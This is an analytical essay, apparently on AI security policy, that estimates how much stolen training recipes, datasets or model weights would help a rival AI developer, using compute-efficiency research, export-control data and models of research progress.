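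The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 comes from an outside website, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. If the true number were ten times lower, the contribution of scale to the rise in log-odds would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, too little to explain the whole increase. But when they repeated their analysis without the models whose estimates came from that website, scale remained the main driver of frontier performance.

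Finally, labs need compute to discover better methods. Kaplan himself calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, a rival with the same research labour as the leader but a tenth of the research compute would improve its methods at about 35% of the leader's pace. Stealing the recipe would give the rival the results of experiments it lacked the compute to run.

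Methods may also be improving faster now than the historical estimates imply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of the drop, and Jiqizhixin (机器之心) notes that capability scores have not accelerated by nearly as much, so the finding doesn't show that *g* has risen sevenfold. Still, it makes a rate of threefold a year look too low for 2026.

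### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Ho gives a reason to suspect this in a review for Epoch AI. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to account for that. Over the same period, however, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it written by other models to teach particular skills. Distillation alone can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

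Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and datasets representative of the years from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ calculations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

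That is slower than most estimates of *g*. The difference may come from post-training, from methods that labs keep secret, or from progress that appears only in larger runs. Patel and Han used at most a ten-millionth of the compute in Anthropic's 10²⁶ threshold, and they warn that careful filtering may help big models less because big models have spare capacity for poor text. They also think newer model designs mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

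If data is that important, a thief has to take different things. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight covers methods of filtering data but not the datasets. The filtering rules may be short, and a rival with its own copy of the web could apply them. The finished dataset is much harder to steal. Patel and Han mention hundreds of trillions of tokens of pre-training text, and at four bytes per token even 100 trillion would be 400 terabytes, far more than a model's weights.

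Reinforcement learning also depends on large collections of practice tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic runs thousands of these, according to 机器之心, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including such tasks. A thief who learned which tasks worked best would avoid some expensive mistakes but would still have to build or buy the tasks. The thief would also need a model good enough to write any synthetic text the recipe uses.

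In Patel and Han's experiment, data accounted for about two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If that held for the hypothetical leader's six-month advantage, a rival that stole only the model design and training settings would multiply its effective compute by 1.4 instead of 2.4, going from a 24th of the leader's to an 18th. To reach a tenth, it would also have to copy or recreate the leader's data.

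## Does a stolen recipe help a rival that has little compute?

A stolen training recipe multiplies the effect of the compute a rival already has, so a rival with very little compute gains very little from it. Stolen weights would give that rival a trained model without a training run. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is somewhere in between, and how much it gains from a recipe depends largely on whether it can also stop running experiments.

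### Multiplying compute or replacing it

The gain from a stolen recipe is proportional to the compute a developer already has. In the equation E = A × C, a method that raises efficiency *m*-fold adds (*m* − 1) × A × C of effective compute. If a recipe triples efficiency, it is worth another $600 million of computing to a developer with $300 million to spend on a training run, and another $6 million to a start-up with $3 million.

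Weights replace both A and C, and the thief needs only enough chips for inference. Even a company with an enormous number of customers can spend less on inference than on research. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Weights are therefore worth most to a rival that could never have trained the model, and a recipe to one with a lot of chips.

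A small developer still gets a better model from a stolen recipe. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so tripling efficiency improves large and small developers' models by about the same amount. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods: more developers can afford any given capability (the access effect), and each developer can do more with its budget (the performance effect). When everyone gets the better methods, the biggest spender reaches each new capability first and has more advanced ones by the time the others can afford it.

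Theft, by contrast, narrows the gap, because the leader already has the methods and only the thief improves. But a thief with little compute mostly gets the access effect, which means it can train the kinds of models others have already built at lower cost. If one of those models is free to download, the thief saves nothing by training its own.

### Methods that work better at scale

This report has so far assumed that the multiplier is the same for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared a modern transformer with a "retro" transformer, which lacked four later improvements such as newer ways of encoding word order, and with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, which reads text one token at a time. They trained each design at several sizes, up to 29 million weights for the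 transformers, and measured how quickly its prediction error fell as compute grew.

The gain from a new method can be written as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) calculations to match the old method with C. Suppose that error above the lowest level any model can reach falls in proportion to C^−α with the old method and C^−β with the new one. Then f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and it increases with compute if β is larger.

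The transformer had the larger exponent. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers had made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and amount of data added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. The modern and retro transformers had almost the same exponent, so the later improvements helped small models about as much as large ones. Most of those improvements each cut the compute needed by less than half.

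Together, the methods they examined made training about 3,360 times as efficient at the 2023 scale but perhaps only 20 times as efficient at 10¹⁶ calculations. On average, the gain a little more than doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. If a leader's current secrets followed the same pattern, a recipe that made the leader's training three times as efficient would make a rival's training only about 1.3 times as efficient at a tenth of the scale. That is a pessimistic case for the rival, because most of the pattern comes from two rare changes that have been public for years.

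The extrapolation is also very long. In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho criticised an earlier version of the study for projecting its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction, but they acknowledge that the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. They did not experiment with better data or reinforcement learning, which are probably a large part of what a thief would want today.

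Their results also show how a thief could overestimate the combined benefit of several stolen methods. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. The benefit also depends on what the rival already uses. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, have an advantage over LSTMs that grows by about 63% a year as training runs get bigger, but their advantage over ordinary transformers, which every serious rival already has, stays at about twofold.

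*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives more reason to think a stolen recipe would help a small rival. It attributes a large portion of the gains in language models to methods that help at any scale, including with very little compute. One example is FlashAttention, which makes training faster without reducing the number of calculations. Gundlach and colleagues' measure excludes such gains, but a rival with too few chips would benefit a good deal from getting more work out of each one. FlashAttention is public, but an unpublished equivalent would be worth stealing for a rival with a small cluster.

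### Copying and the tenfold gap

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho argues that copying methods probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Even if a rival copied every method the leader had, the leader would still have ten times the effective compute. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

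Copying also takes time. Even a rival that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Working out the methods takes longer. An academic team needed about seven months to build an approximate version of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and it scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. Reasoning models spread faster. Several labs had their own within months of OpenAI's o1, and Ho had heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

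Ho adds that ideas travel in both directions. Researchers move between rich and poor labs, and rich labs read the papers that poor ones publish. Finally, MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on computing for experiments than on the training runs for the models they release, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn what works by copying.

Ho is discussing gossip, job changes and reverse engineering, and theft can avoid some of their problems. A spy might get the recipe while the leader's own model is still training, so that the two runs finish close together. Stolen knowledge also flows only from the leader to the rival. Still, the thief's methods end up no better than the leader's, so a rival that trains with a tenth of the leader's compute remains a factor of ten behind. This argument is weakest where it assumes that a rival with a tenth of the leader's total compute must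 also train with a tenth as much.

### Skipping the experiments

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their spending on research computing. The final training runs of released models took 9.6% of it at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Total spending was $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, compared with $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai over later twelve-month periods.

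Ho cites the two Chinese companies' spending as evidence that copying achieves little. I think it is at least as good evidence of how much a thorough theft could save. Published papers mostly describe what worked, and rumours are vaguer. A lab's internal records would also show which ideas failed, which looked good in small models but stopped working in larger ones, and which settings ruined a large run. A rival with those records could avoid spending money on the same failures.

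*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also models capability as depending on A × C, but A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × X^λ, where X is the compute used for experiments and β and λ are positive numbers. Stealing a recipe raises A immediately, without the rival having to run the years of experiments that produced the recipe. It leaves C unchanged unless the rival moves chips from experiments to training.

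Some experiments need more compute than a small rival can get. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that developing some methods takes a huge number of calculations, because researchers have to train large models. Other methods take few calculations but need many chips at once, as when engineers test a new way of splitting a training run across a cluster. A rival with a few thousand chips cannot check whether such a method works on a hundred thousand. It could learn this from stolen results, but it would have little use for the answer until it had a bigger cluster.

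A company with Z.ai's figures would spend about $27 million of its $216 million on final runs and $189 million on everything else. If stolen records let it halve that $189 million, it could spend about $121 million on final runs, or 4.6 times as much. This is only an illustration, but the gain is larger than the 2.4-fold gain from a six-month lead in methods when progress is sixfold a year. The two gains would also combine, since one raises C and the other raises A.

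If a leader used only a tenth of its research computing for final training runs, a rival with a tenth as much computing could in principle match it by using everything for final runs. That would be reckless, and no real theft would be complete enough to allow it. Some of the leader's other computing goes to producing synthetic data and adapting methods to its own chips and data, and the thief would still have to do both for itself. A rival that stopped experimenting would also have nothing new when the stolen methods went out of date.

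The evidence that followers save on experiments is weak so far. Followers that do should put a larger share of their computing into final runs than a leader does. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai is known to have had a leader's records, so their shares are of little use in estimating what a thief could save.

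Anthropic's recent figures make the possible saving look bigger. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Kaplan says most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. That many calculations would cost roughly $120 million to $560 million under Denain and Wu's assumptions about the price and use of Nvidia's H800 chips in pre-training. The cost would be higher for a model with a lot of reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently. Even so, a rival that knew the recipe and had a tenth of Anthropic's spending could probably pay for a run of that size out of a single quarter's budget.

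Many proposals for international AI agreements depend on monitoring large clusters, as a contributor to backslashN's discussion thread pointed out. The contributor worried that if frontier models need less compute than people thought, monitors could miss a smaller cluster that uses the latest methods. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and that newer methods might give about three times the effective compute. If those guesses are right, someone with the new recipe could train an equal model with 10²⁶ calculations, which is still a large run.

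### An accounting test

By the earlier estimate, the hypothetical rival has nothing to gain from the leader's recipe, because its own methods appear to be better. It is only six months behind with a tenth of the compute. At the growth rates used in that estimate (sixfold a year from methods and fivefold from compute), effective compute grows 30-fold in a year, or about 5.5-fold in six months. The rival therefore has about 1/5.5 of the leader's effective compute with 1/10 of the leader's actual compute, which makes its methods about 1.8 times as efficient.

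Taken literally, this implies that the leader should be stealing from the rival. That could make sense, since Ho notes that having little compute pushes labs to take risks on efficient methods, and that DeepSeek has developed several notable ones. He also gives a real case with similar numbers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, yet R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks within months.

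But an ordinary follower would look this efficient too. Six months ago, when the leader reached the rival's present level, it had about 45% of its current compute. The rival has reached that level with 10% of the leader's current compute, a 4.5-fold reduction in half a year, or 20-fold in a year. That happens to equal the best guess of Aaron Scher at MIRI for catch-up progress. The rival seems better than the leader only because of the test's assumption that the leader's own methods improve more slowly, at sixfold a year.

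Distillation explains part of the difference, because the rival benefits from another developer's computing, which isn't counted in the rival's own total. Epoch AI guesses that this could narrow a compute gap several-fold. Comparing whole companies is also a problem, because a company's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its main training run. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

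The next table repeats the test with different assumptions. In two rows, the leader uses the same share of its research computing for final runs as OpenAI does, and the rival uses the same share as MiniMax. In two rows, distillation accounts for a threefold saving. That figure is invented, but it is in the middle of the range that seems plausible.

| Assumptions | Rival's training compute, as a share of the leader's | Efficiency of the rival's own methods, relative to the leader's | Gain from the leader's recipe |
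|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no distillation | 10% | 1.8 | None |
| Different shares, no distillation | 24% | 0.8 | 1.3 times |
| Equal shares, with distillation | 10% | 0.6 | 1.6 times |
| Different shares, with distillation | 24% | 0.3 | 3.9 times |

So the same rival, six months behind with a tenth of the compute, might gain nothing from the leader's recipe, or it might gain nearly as much as it would from quadrupling its chips. The higher estimate is probably too high, because a better recipe may overlap with what the rival already gets from distillation. An outsider who knows only a rival's lag and total compute cannot tell whether its methods are poor.

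### Chip export controls

American export controls limit how many advanced AI chips Chinese companies can buy. A company that can buy chips freely would never pay more for a recipe than the price of the chips it replaces. The controls remove that limit, because the extra chips may not be available at any price. But they also leave a developer with fewer chips to use the recipe on. A recipe that makes each chip three times as productive is worth 60,000 extra chips to a developer with 30,000, but only 6,000 to a developer with 3,000. I expect a recipe to be worth most to a Chinese developer that has enough chips for a serious training run and can't get more.

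By the same logic, loosening the controls would help China get more out of recipes it had already stolen. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. For now, its domestic supply is small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

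Export controls have mixed effects on the value of stolen weights too. They make it harder for a Chinese developer to train an equivalent model itself, which makes stolen weights more useful to it. They could also delay new open-weight models, the best of which come from Chinese companies, so stolen weights would stay exclusive for longer. But the controls limit the chips the thief needs to serve customers.

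Chinese hardware may become relatively better suited to running models than to training them. Running a large model depends heavily on fast memory, and Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in the supply of usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. If these projections hold, Huawei will catch up faster in memory than in computing power, which would help a rival that stole weights more than one that stole a recipe.

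A company can also rent chips abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, MiniMax says in its prospectus that it has no training clusters of its own. Renting suits a stolen recipe better than stolen weights, because a training run that uses secret methods looks much like any other, while running a stolen model on rented machines means putting the weights on somebody else's computers.

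## Do stolen secrets keep paying in later models?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen method helps with every later model, and that the gains from an early theft of reinforcement learning from human feedback would have compounded. But gains compound only if the thief's advantage grows from one model to the next, and both the standard economic model of research and the history of AI methods suggest that it normally shrinks. If a stolen method makes a rival's training three times as efficient, the rival's remaining advantage after two years is probably less than twofold.

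### Methods that last and methods that don't

According to the RAND researchers, a secret can lose its value either because a better method replaces it or because another developer discovers it independently. Several of the most important AI methods have never been replaced, but none of them stayed exclusive for long.

The transformer has been the standard design for language models since soon after Google researchers described it in 2017. A thief who had learned of it a year earlier could still be using it today, but would have lost the exclusive benefit when the researchers published it. Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training, has also lasted. Gundlach and colleagues found that it made training less than twice as efficient as the simpler rule they compared it with did, and that the gain was about the same at every scale. Mixture-of-experts designs have lasted too,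 and DeepSeek's elaborate version may triple efficiency instead of doubling it, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model improves with size, data and compute. The version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 led developers to build models that were too big for their training data, and Google's DeepMind published the correction in 2022. Someone who copied a lab's training plans between those dates might have copied the mistake. Buck and Anders (2026), in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, write that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the better formula before DeepMind published it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the better formula was worth nearly four times the compute at 2023 scale. It was a real secret, but at least three labs had it.

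Other methods solve a problem, but better ones later replace them. Early transformers needed too much memory to handle long texts efficiently. In 2019 a technique called multi-query attention fixed this but made the models somewhat worse, and two later techniques have since recovered most of the lost quality.

A lot of engineering work also applies only to one set-up. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, then buys more chips and sees the figure drop to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Getting back to 60% would make training 1.5 times as fast, but the lab's engineers would have to do similar work for the next cluster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that such gains can't keep multiplying, because no chip can do more than 100% of its capacity. Its author has never trained a language model, but this point requires little experience.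 A thief with different chips would also gain less from this work.

RAND's example is weaker than it looks. It cites a 2017 paper as the first public description of learning from human feedback. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019, and Epoch AI's February 2026 review of software progress suggests that the technique would not have been worth using on models that small. A thief who took the core idea before publication would therefore have had nothing to use it on until everyone else could read about it. The more valuable secret was how to make the technique work on large language models, which OpenAI described in March 2022. Someone who stole that a year earlier could have used it immediately, but would have had only a year's lead before it was published.

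### A head start or faster progress

Even if nobody else discovers a stolen method, its benefit can fade as the rival's own research progresses. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the usual equation for this, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If A is the efficiency of a developer's methods and R its research effort, then

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

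Here θ is the productivity of research, and λ measures how much faster results come when effort increases. Twice the effort gives twice the progress if λ = 1, and less if λ is smaller, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how much harder improvements become as methods get better. With β = 0, a given effort always improves methods by the same percentage. With β = 1, it always adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage.

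Multiplying both sides by βA^(β−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of A^β and removes A from the right. Adding this up over time gives

A^β = A₀^β + βθ∫R^λ dt

A theft raises A₀, the starting level. The other term depends only on the rival's own research, so the theft leaves it unchanged.

This example assumes that β = 1 and that the rival's research adds one unit of efficiency in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. The next table compares the efficiency of the rival's methods with and without a theft that triples it at the start.

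| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without theft | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| With theft | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Advantage from the theft | 3 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |

The thief stays two units ahead throughout, but that lead saves it less and less time. At the start, it would have needed a year and a half to make that much progress on its own. By the end of the third year, when its research is about to add eight units a year, it would need three months.

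With β = 0, the advantage would stay threefold, so a stolen method would help every later model by the same amount. The advantage would grow only if β were negative, meaning that each improvement made the next one easier to find.

### What is known about β

Nobody has measured β well for language models. Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of its efficiency and daily records of how many tests its developers ran, and they estimated β at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07.

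The estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning, 0.99 and 1.02, are only weak evidence that the true value is about one. Each was based on a single figure for the field's overall rate of progress, and the prior assumption already had a median of one. The 90% ranges ran from about 0.2 to 4. The prior also ruled out negative values, so these two estimates couldn't have shown a growing advantage even if there was one.

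*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.32 by default and allows for about tenfold uncertainty. It derives 0.32 by dividing an assumed λ of 0.4 by a typical result from Erdil and colleagues, so the figure isn't independent evidence.

Doing better is hard because research effort and efficiency have both grown exponentially, and we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from such data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts this ratio at about one, since methods and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. If methods now improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses in its review, while inputs still triple, the ratio is about two. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) reports values on both sides of one, with very large uncertainty. If λ is between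 0.4 and 1 and the ratio is between one and two, β is between about 0.2 and 1. A stolen advantage would then shrink, though it would take years to disappear if β is near 0.2.

This could change if AI models do enough of the research themselves, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

### Secrets that speed up research

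Some secrets raise θ instead of A. According to Epoch AI's review, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. A lab that could reliably tell from small experiments which ideas would work in a large run would waste much less research. Stealing that lab's testing methods would help a rival make further discoveries itself.

Suppose such a theft doubles θ in the example with β = 1. The rival's research now adds two, four and eight units, so its methods go from 1 to 3, 7 and 15 instead of 2, 4 and 8. Its methods are then 1.5, 1.75 and almost 1.9 times the level they would have reached without the theft, and this ratio approaches two. With β = 0.5 it would approach four. This is the nearest thing to compounding in the model, although the ratio has a ceiling unless β is zero or less. A rival that has stopped doing research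 to save money gains nothing from this kind of theft.

A stolen method can also raise R by increasing revenue. If it gives the rival a better product, the rival can spend the extra revenue on more chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that loops of this kind already operate within AI companies. A Chinese developer that can't buy more chips at any price would benefit less.

### One theft or a standing leak

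A burglar who copies a lab's files once gets its methods as they were that day. A spy on the staff, or a hacker who keeps access to the lab's systems, can send new methods every month. Suppose the leader's methods improve sixfold a year and the rival's would always be six months behind without theft. Suppose also that the rival can use what it steals immediately, which is optimistic. The table shows how much better the rival's methods are than they would have been, first for a single complete theft and then for a leak that passes on everything a month late.

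| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theft, β = 1 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.04 times |
| One theft, β = 0.48 | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| One theft, β = 0.32 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Standing leak | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |

So after two years the leak is worth far more than the single theft, although it gave the rival slightly less at the start. Through the leak, the rival can also learn when the leader changes its mind. In 2021, a rival with a source inside OpenAI or Anthropic might have learned that the published scaling laws were wrong, while one that had copied the files a year earlier might still have been following them.

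Buck and Anders offer one of the few estimates of what continuous inside access is worth. Buck, who works on AI safety outside the big AI companies, guesses that working at one would be as informative as seeing what outsiders will know in two and a half months. Most of the company staff he asked gave similar answers. If training methods reach outsiders after the same delay and improve sixfold a year, a permanent leak would help a rival about as much as having 1.5 times the compute.

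But that may be too low for a competing developer. Buck was asking what would help him make AI safer, and he ranked new algorithms as the least important kind of inside information for that. He also already hears a lot of gossip from people at AI companies. On the other hand, no single employee sees everything. He estimates that a technical employee has more than half of the information that separates a well-connected outsider from the chief executive.

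### How fast rivals rebuild methods without stealing them

The academics who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in about seven months knew little more than the outline of DeepMind's design. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021), they describe trying many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. Their first version, which had one part for the protein's sequence and one for the distances between its building blocks, already beat the next best system after AlphaFold 2. They then added a third part for positions in space.

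Their system was less accurate than the original, but Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the training compute. DeepMind published its own method on the same day, 15 July 2021. Anyone who had stolen the method when the results came out would have had it for about seven months before it was free to read.

Reasoning models took longer to become public knowledge, mainly because OpenAI said nothing about them at first. Buck and Anders date the project behind them, known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a paper on its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. A thief who learned the method in November 2023 would have had ten months before competitors saw that it worked, and four more before they could read how to build something similar. A thief who learned it on the day of o1's release would have saved a few months at most.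 If Anthropic rebuilt the method in two weeks, as Epoch AI's Ho heard, a lab that capable would have saved almost no time by stealing it.

Much of the value of such a secret may therefore lie in knowing that an approach works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it. Buck heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about training models to reason this way. If so, OpenAI was probably guarding the idea less carefully than it would have otherwise.

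These two cases probably make copying look easier than it usually is. People remember them because the copies succeeded, and both methods produced results that were easy to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a subtle training trick may leave no sign an outsider could detect. Competitors wouldn't know there was anything to rebuild, so a thief could benefit from the trick for much longer.

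### Growing secrecy

Rivals work out leading labs' methods from products, papers, gossip and new employees. If the labs cut off these sources, this will take longer, and stolen secrets will stay exclusive for longer.

Buck and Anders expect that, in the short term, competition will discourage companies from withholding their models. OpenAI finished the main training run for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing the model, and they doubt that any lab could now wait that long. But a company with a comfortable lead, perhaps because its own models were speeding up its research, would have less reason to release anything. It could keep its best models for internal use, so rivals would not learn what was possible. Companies are also selling more finished products, such as research assistants and coding agents, which reveal less about the model underneath.

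Regulation and pressure from employees could lead companies to keep sharing some information. A California law already requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally, though these reports don't have to explain how the models were trained. Open-weight developers also publish much of what they know about reinforcement learning, though they keep their training data mix secret.

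Secrecy delays independent discovery, but it doesn't stop better methods from replacing old ones. A method that will be obsolete in a year gives at most a year's advantage, however well everyone keeps it secret.

### A few large innovations

On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023 to two advances, the transformer and the corrected scaling laws. They conclude that progress comes more in large jumps than in a smooth trend. If they're right, a rival that steals training methods once will mostly get small improvements, while one with ongoing access has a better chance of getting the next advance as important as the transformer.

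*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the older threefold estimate, estimates a much smaller gain from the transformer, about sevenfold, or roughly 20% of the progress over nine years. It finds no clear slowdown afterwards. The disagreement is largely about the scale of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, less than a quarter of its advantage at 2023 levels.

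A stolen method of this kind would help more in later models, because its benefit grows as the thief's training runs get larger. But this growing advantage is only over developers still using the older design, and after 2017 no serious competitor had to use it. The thief also needs more compute for the benefit to grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the developer's methods and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better methods add nothing until the developer has more compute. A rival short of chips might wait years to benefit from such a secret, and by then it would probably be public.

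Better data may also explain much of the progress. Epoch AI notes in its review that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits that explanation better. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, while developers can keep producing new data for post-training. A thief who took the filtering rules would get that boost, but would need continuing access to learn which new practice tasks worked.

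Even the leading developer may not know which of its secrets will matter most in later models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that methods whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so a lab may not recognise their value until it has paid for a large training run. A thief who broke in before that run could easily miss the most valuable method.

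## What can a thief build from stolen weights?

Stolen weights can lose most of their value within months, once an equally good model is free to download. Before then, a thief can use them to make its next model by training the stolen model further or by training a new one on its outputs.

### What the file shows about the recipe

A weights file contains large tables of numbers, and their dimensions show most of the model's architecture. One table has a row for every token in the model's vocabulary. The thief can count the repeated blocks to find the number of layers and, in a mixture-of-experts model, can count the experts too. A few details, such as how many experts the model uses for each token, are instead in the code and settings needed to run it.

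Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks a thief would learn the architecture "but not much else". For example, the thief could work out N, the number of weights the model uses for each token, but not D, the number of tokens in the training text. By a standard approximation, pre-training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a public upper limit on the calculations would give the thief an upper limit on D. If N is 100 billion and the developer has said publicly that it used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, D must be below about 167 trillion tokens. The thief would still not know which texts the developer chose or how it filtered them.

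The file also lacks the training settings, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning and any record of failed attempts. A thief can get a model to repeat some text it has memorised, but this is a small and unrepresentative sample of the training data.

One exception, according to Banerjee, is that a thief could ask the model about the company's secrets if the developer had trained it on internal documents. A reader of the post doubted that current models have seen such documents. Banerjee also thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

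### Training the stolen model further

The cheapest option is fine-tuning, in which the thief trains the stolen model on examples of the behaviour it wants. This requires good examples and more memory than running the model does. With Adam, a common training method, each weight takes up about 16 bytes, because the software also stores the latest adjustments and running averages. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need 16 terabytes of memory, which would take at least 114 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Running the same model at two bytes per weight would take at least 15 chips. The thief can reduce the extra memory needed for training by training only a small set of added weights.

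Fine-tuning is good for changing a model's style or specialising it, but it is a poor way to add a lot of new knowledge. Too much training on a narrow subject can damage the model's other abilities. The thief must also keep the original architecture, even if a different one would suit its chips better.

Continued reinforcement learning can take the stolen model beyond what its developer achieved. The thief needs tasks with reliable scoring, enough chips for the model to attempt each task many times, and a model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each task. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it will fail every attempt on about 98% of the tasks and learn almost nothing from them. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, it will solve more than 80% of the tasks at least once. A strong stolen model can therefore learn from tasks that are too hard for a weaker model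 to learn from.

A thief that releases a further-trained copy also risks discovery. Banerjee notes that a developer could secretly train its model to react to a passphrase, then try the phrase on a suspected copy. Even without a passphrase, outsiders may notice similarities to the original. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI published a paper alleging that one of Huawei's Pangu models had copied elements of an Alibaba model. Huawei's lab denied building the model by further training another manufacturer's, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

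### Using the stolen model as a teacher

A thief that wants its own architecture can use the stolen model to generate training data for a new model. It needs a wide range of prompts, chips for inference and some way to discard bad answers. At RAND's figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost under $500,000. The new model will copy the stolen model's mistakes along with its abilities, and if the prompts are too similar to each other, it will learn only a narrow set of skills.

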